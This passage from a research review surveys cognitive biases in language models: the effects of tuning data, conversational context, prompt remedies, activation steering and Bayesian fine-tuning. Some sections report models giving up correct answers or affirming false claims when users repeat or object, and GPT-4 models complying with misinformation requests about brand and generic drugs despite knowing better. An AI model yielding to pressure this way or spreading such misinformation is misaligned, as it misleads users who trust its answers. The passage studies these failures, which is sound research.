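Tuning moved the score in the human direction in 14 of the 15 comparisons. This may be partly because wording can't mislead a model that barely understands the question. On the decoy questions, the original DaVinci chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was. The weakest models in Hagendorff and colleagues' tests avoided tempting answers for a similar reason.

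Among the GPT-3 models, those that were more accurate on the logic problems also showed more belief bias. GPT-4 was an exception, with 84% accuracy and less belief bias than either tuned GPT-3 model. But its decoy score was 0.38 when the decoy favoured the more expensive product, compared with 0.00 for Davinci-003 in the same format. This resembles the split that Bini and colleagues found between beliefs and choices, although GPT-4's certainty effect was smaller than Davinci-003's.

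### Swapping the training data

Instruction tuning might create these biases, or it might bring out something the base model already had. To find out, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, started with two open models that tuning had pushed in opposite directions. The belief score on valid arguments had gone from 0.04 to −0.32 for OLMo-7B, and from −0.03 to 0.50 for T5-11B. They were also tuned on different instruction data, OLMo on conversations (Tulu-2) and T5 on more than 1,000 language tasks (Flan).

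To measure how much the scores vary by chance, the researchers first repeated each model's own tuning three times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. They then swapped the data, tuning OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2, again with three seeds each. This gave them twelve newly tuned models, three for each combination of base model and data. They scored every model on 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, and treated the 32 scores as the model's profile. They then grouped the profiles once by base model and once by instruction data, and checked which grouping put similar profiles together.

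One of their measures, the silhouette score, compares a model's average distance $a$ from its own group with its average distance $b$ from the other group:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}.$$

A score of 1 means that the groups are perfectly distinct, and a score near 0 means that the grouping is no use.

| Grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
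|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Random labels | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

The base model mattered more than the instruction data. After the instruction data was swapped, most OLMo models kept their negative scores on the certainty effect and belief bias, and most T5 models kept their positive ones. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned showed the same pattern.

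Still, their conclusion that pretraining mainly shapes the biases is too strong. A score of 0.104 is closer to useless than to perfect. They also report the ratio of variation between groups to variation within them, which implies that the base model accounts for about a fifth of the differences between profiles, compared with nearly a tenth for random labels. Much of the rest must come from chance during tuning or from how a particular base model responds to particular data.

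The experiment also doesn't show that human text is the cause. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as training text, and OLMo's negative scores run opposite to the human bias, which is hard to explain as imitation of human text. Neither model was trained with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so the result may not hold for current reasoning models. It does suggest that training an existing base model on a new set of good instructions won't reliably remove a bias.

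### A message before the question

Most bias tests ask a question with nothing before it, but people usually ask for advice in the middle of a conversation. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested eight models on nine biases from the same benchmark in three conditions: the question alone, the question after a neutral message from the user, and the question after a message in which the user showed a bias. The table gives the average magnitude of the bias score for four of the models.

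| Model | Question alone | After a neutral message | After a biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

Compared with the question alone, a biased message raised the score in six of the eight models. But a neutral message raised it in seven, and in six models it had a larger effect than the biased one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the total change splits into

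$$\underbrace{(0.436 - 0.350)}_{\text{any message}} + \underbrace{(0.401 - 0.436)}_{\text{biased content}} = 0.051.$$

So the user's bias mostly reduced the model's. Models also didn't adopt the particular bias that the user showed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the content of a biased message changed the matching bias by −0.020 and the other biases by −0.026, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The type of bias being tested mattered more than whether it matched the user's. Almost any message increased the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take.

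The effect of a neutral message may partly come from how the researchers built the conversations. When the question was asked alone, everything was in one prompt. In the conversations, the background came first and the manipulated text came later, right beside the question, which could easily make the manipulation more noticeable. Bias magnitudes also grow with random variation, so a higher score after a message isn't necessarily a stronger human bias. The higher score does show that tests on isolated questions can misjudge how a model behaves in conversation.

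### Repeating a false statement

If the same person says 50 times that a square has five sides, the repetitions add no evidence, so someone who follows Bayes' rule would not change their mind. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona repeated each of 100 false statements 50 times to seven models. Annotators then judged whether each reply affirmed the statement.

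GPT-3.5 affirmed 3 of the 100 statements at first and 18 by the fiftieth repetition. Across all 5,000 replies per model, GPT-3.5 had the highest affirmation rate at 12.3%, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro at 3.1%. The other models stayed below 1.5%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate at 0.08%, or four replies. In some conversations, the model alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement, so its final answer depended on when the user stopped asking.

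The researchers then showed each model its own false replies in new conversations. The University of Arizona's *Study*, a news release about the experiment, reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all of theirs. These models evidently had the knowledge but failed to use it under pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its four errors. When a model rarely gives in to pressure, most of its errors may be claims it really believes, but four cases are too few to tell.

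A 33-step sequence of increasingly hostile arguments gave a less useful result. DeepSeek-R1 was rated the most persuadable model, mainly because it often replied with sarcasm that the annotators couldn't interpret reliably.

Error rates can depend as much on the statement as on the model. Obscure statements made up 18% of the prompts but 23.4% of the affirmations. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes an audit of five chatbots on facts about 1,000 films and 1,000 novels, many presumably much less familiar than the shape of a square. Gemini and DeepSeek accepted falsehoods nearly half the time after a subtle nudge, while Claude resisted best.

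More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) discusses a November 2026 report by UNESCO and University College London, whose researchers objected to models' correct answers about the climate. All 15 models gave up a significant share of their answers, mostly at the first objection. The report doesn't break down these results by model, so we can't tell from it whether the more capable ones held out better. In Illingworth's own 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, only one of the three gave way.

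### Fixing an error with one line

A remedy can reveal what kind of error a model makes. If one line of instructions fixes an error without supplying the answer, the model probably had the ability already and wasn't using it, because one line can't teach a model much. It is harder to interpret a line that doesn't fix the error, because a better one might have worked.

The effects of such instructions vary widely. Telling GLM-5.1 to check real-world requirements more than doubled its pass rate on impossible errands. Telling models to act as rational investors raised their share of rational choices by only about four percentage points, and restating the numbers in a prompt reduced anchoring by about a tenth.

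*When Helpfulness Backfires* gives one of the clearest examples of models failing to use knowledge they have. Its experiments used requests for misinformation that made no sense to anyone who knew that a brand-name drug and its generic version are the same. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could match the names almost perfectly, but complied with all 50 requests. When the prompt allowed refusal, GPT-4 refused 32 and GPT-4o refused 31. This made little difference to the Llama models. The compliance may reflect obedience more than bad reasoning, but a user who trusts the reply is misinformed either way.

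General advice to think well is less reliable. *CogBias* tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B with an instruction to think carefully, rely on objective facts and expected outcomes, and consider every option fairly. The table shows how often a model's answer to a manipulated question matched its answer to the neutral version.

| Bias | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Change |
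|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | 16.5% | 24.2% | +7.7 |
| Framing | 17.7% | 24.3% | +6.6 |
| Disposition effect (selling winners, keeping losers) | 82.4% | 62.8% | −19.6 |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 42.8% | 21.8% | −21.0 |

Even with the instruction, framing changed three answers in four. Each percentage comes from about 300 answers, so the changes have a standard error of three or four points if the answers are independent. The improvement for framing is about two standard errors and was among the best results for 30 biases, so chance may have contributed. The drop for hyperbolic discounting is more than five standard errors, which is much harder to explain by chance.

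That drop may reflect a general change in the models' preferences rather than more bias. In the examples from *CogBias*, the instruction appears only with the manipulated question, while the neutral answer used for comparison comes from a prompt without it. If advice to consider expected outcomes made a model wait for a larger payment in both versions, its two answers would agree. But the score would still fall, because the answer to the manipulated question would no longer match the neutral answer given without the advice. Adding the instruction to both versions would separate a change in bias from a general change in preference.

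The most impressive result, a 40.5-point drop in how much the models favoured the first option in opinion surveys, has a similar problem. The prompt told the models that the options were in random order, but the researchers also shuffled them. A model with firm opinions would choose the first option less often after the shuffle even if it ignored what the prompt said about the order.

### Changing a model's internal activity

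Another approach skips the prompt and changes the numbers that a model computes while it reads. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, $h$. The researchers behind *CogBias* compared these lists for prompts that encouraged a bias and prompts that warned against it. The average difference between them, $v$, gave a direction associated with the bias, and they subtracted a multiple of it as the model worked:

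$$h' = h - \alpha v.$$

At the best settings, this reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32%. Llama lost less than one point on average across 25 other benchmarks, while Qwen lost 19 points when the researchers targeted biases in judgement.

Subtracting a random direction also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. A direction learned from one family of biases worked about as well on another. Much of the benefit may therefore come from disturbing the model's usual processing rather than from switching off stored biases, in which case we learn little about whether the model already had a better way of reasoning. The researchers also tried 93 combinations of layer and strength on 100 samples per family, and picking the best of so many settings tends to exaggerate the effect.

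### Teaching Bayes' rule by example

When prompting doesn't remove an error, developers can train the model further. If the error disappears only after a lot of new training, the model probably lacked the ability and had to learn it. If a little training is enough, the result is more ambiguous, because the model may have had the ability all along. Itzhak and colleagues point to earlier work in which 1,000 good examples brought out strong abilities that a base model already had.

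A program can use Bayes' rule to calculate the correct probabilities for many problems, and developers can train a language model to reproduce them. This method, known as Bayesian teaching, would help most if models didn't know how to update their beliefs. But in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict flips of a biased coin and found that they broadly updated as Bayes' rule requires, but often started from poor beliefs about the coin.

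Suppose a model starts out as confident as someone who has already seen eight heads and two tails, so it expects heads 80% of the time. After $n$ new flips with $k$ heads, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{8 + k}{10 + n}.$$

If the coin really lands heads 30% of the time, the estimate falls to about 55% after ten flips and about 35% after a hundred. A tester who stopped after ten flips might conclude that the model can't update, when it is updating correctly from a bad starting point. Enough examples in the prompt fix this error without new training. But Gupta and colleagues also found that the flips in the prompt outweighed an explicit statement of the coin's bias, so the models did not fully use the information they were given.

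Training on Bayesian answers may therefore correct how a model updates its beliefs but leave its starting beliefs wrong. The title of *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* states the same limit. A model that applies Bayes' rule perfectly to the medical test will still give a patient the wrong risk if it is wrong about how common the disease is.

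Such training would make a model more rational in general only if the skill carried over to unfamiliar problems. Other experiments with targeted training have had mixed results. Jhaveri and colleagues found that practice at disproving guesses also helped a small model with competition mathematics, but Spiesberger and colleagues found that practice on reworded test problems mostly didn't help with related benchmarks.

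### A model trained for calibrated decisions

Jev, the decision model that solved the original conjunction problem but failed the edited one, shows that specialised training can have uneven results. Its developer, TypeSafe, trained it to return choices with calibrated probabilities instead of written answers. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* reports 41,500 of Jev's responses from autumn 2026.

Jev appeared to do well. It answered each of nine trick questions correctly in all 500 attempts, and it never put more money into a failing project because of what had already been spent. It also chose the certain option in at least 97% of responses, whether the question described gains or losses.

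Jev's probabilities were less steady than its choices. In the original framing problem, describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability it gave to the gamble by 34 points on average. In an edited version, the same change lowered it by about 11 points. Software that acts only when a probability passes a threshold could therefore behave differently depending on the wording, even though Jev's preferred option stays the same.

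Irrelevant numbers also affected Jev's answers. It recommended a sentence 0.3 months longer for the same shoplifter when told that two dice had totaled 9 than when told they had totaled 3. In an earlier experiment with legal professionals, the difference was about 2.5 months.

To check that the result on the edited conjunction problem wasn't a fluke, the researchers wrote 30 more problems. Jev got 54% of its answers wrong. It was always right on eleven of the problems and always wrong on nine, and on two others its accuracy went from 0% to 100% when the answer options were swapped. Jev must have at least partly learned the conjunction rule, or something like it, but it doesn't apply it reliably.

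These results don't refute the claim that broad capability brings rationality, because TypeSafe built Jev for fast, cheap decisions. They also don't show what the training changed, since there was no version of Jev without it to compare. But they do show that calibration doesn't rule out confident errors on particular problems. On the edited problem, Jev gave its wrong answer an average probability of about 97.5%. A model can do that and still be perfectly calibrated if it gives the same probability to its answers on 39 other problems and gets them all right.
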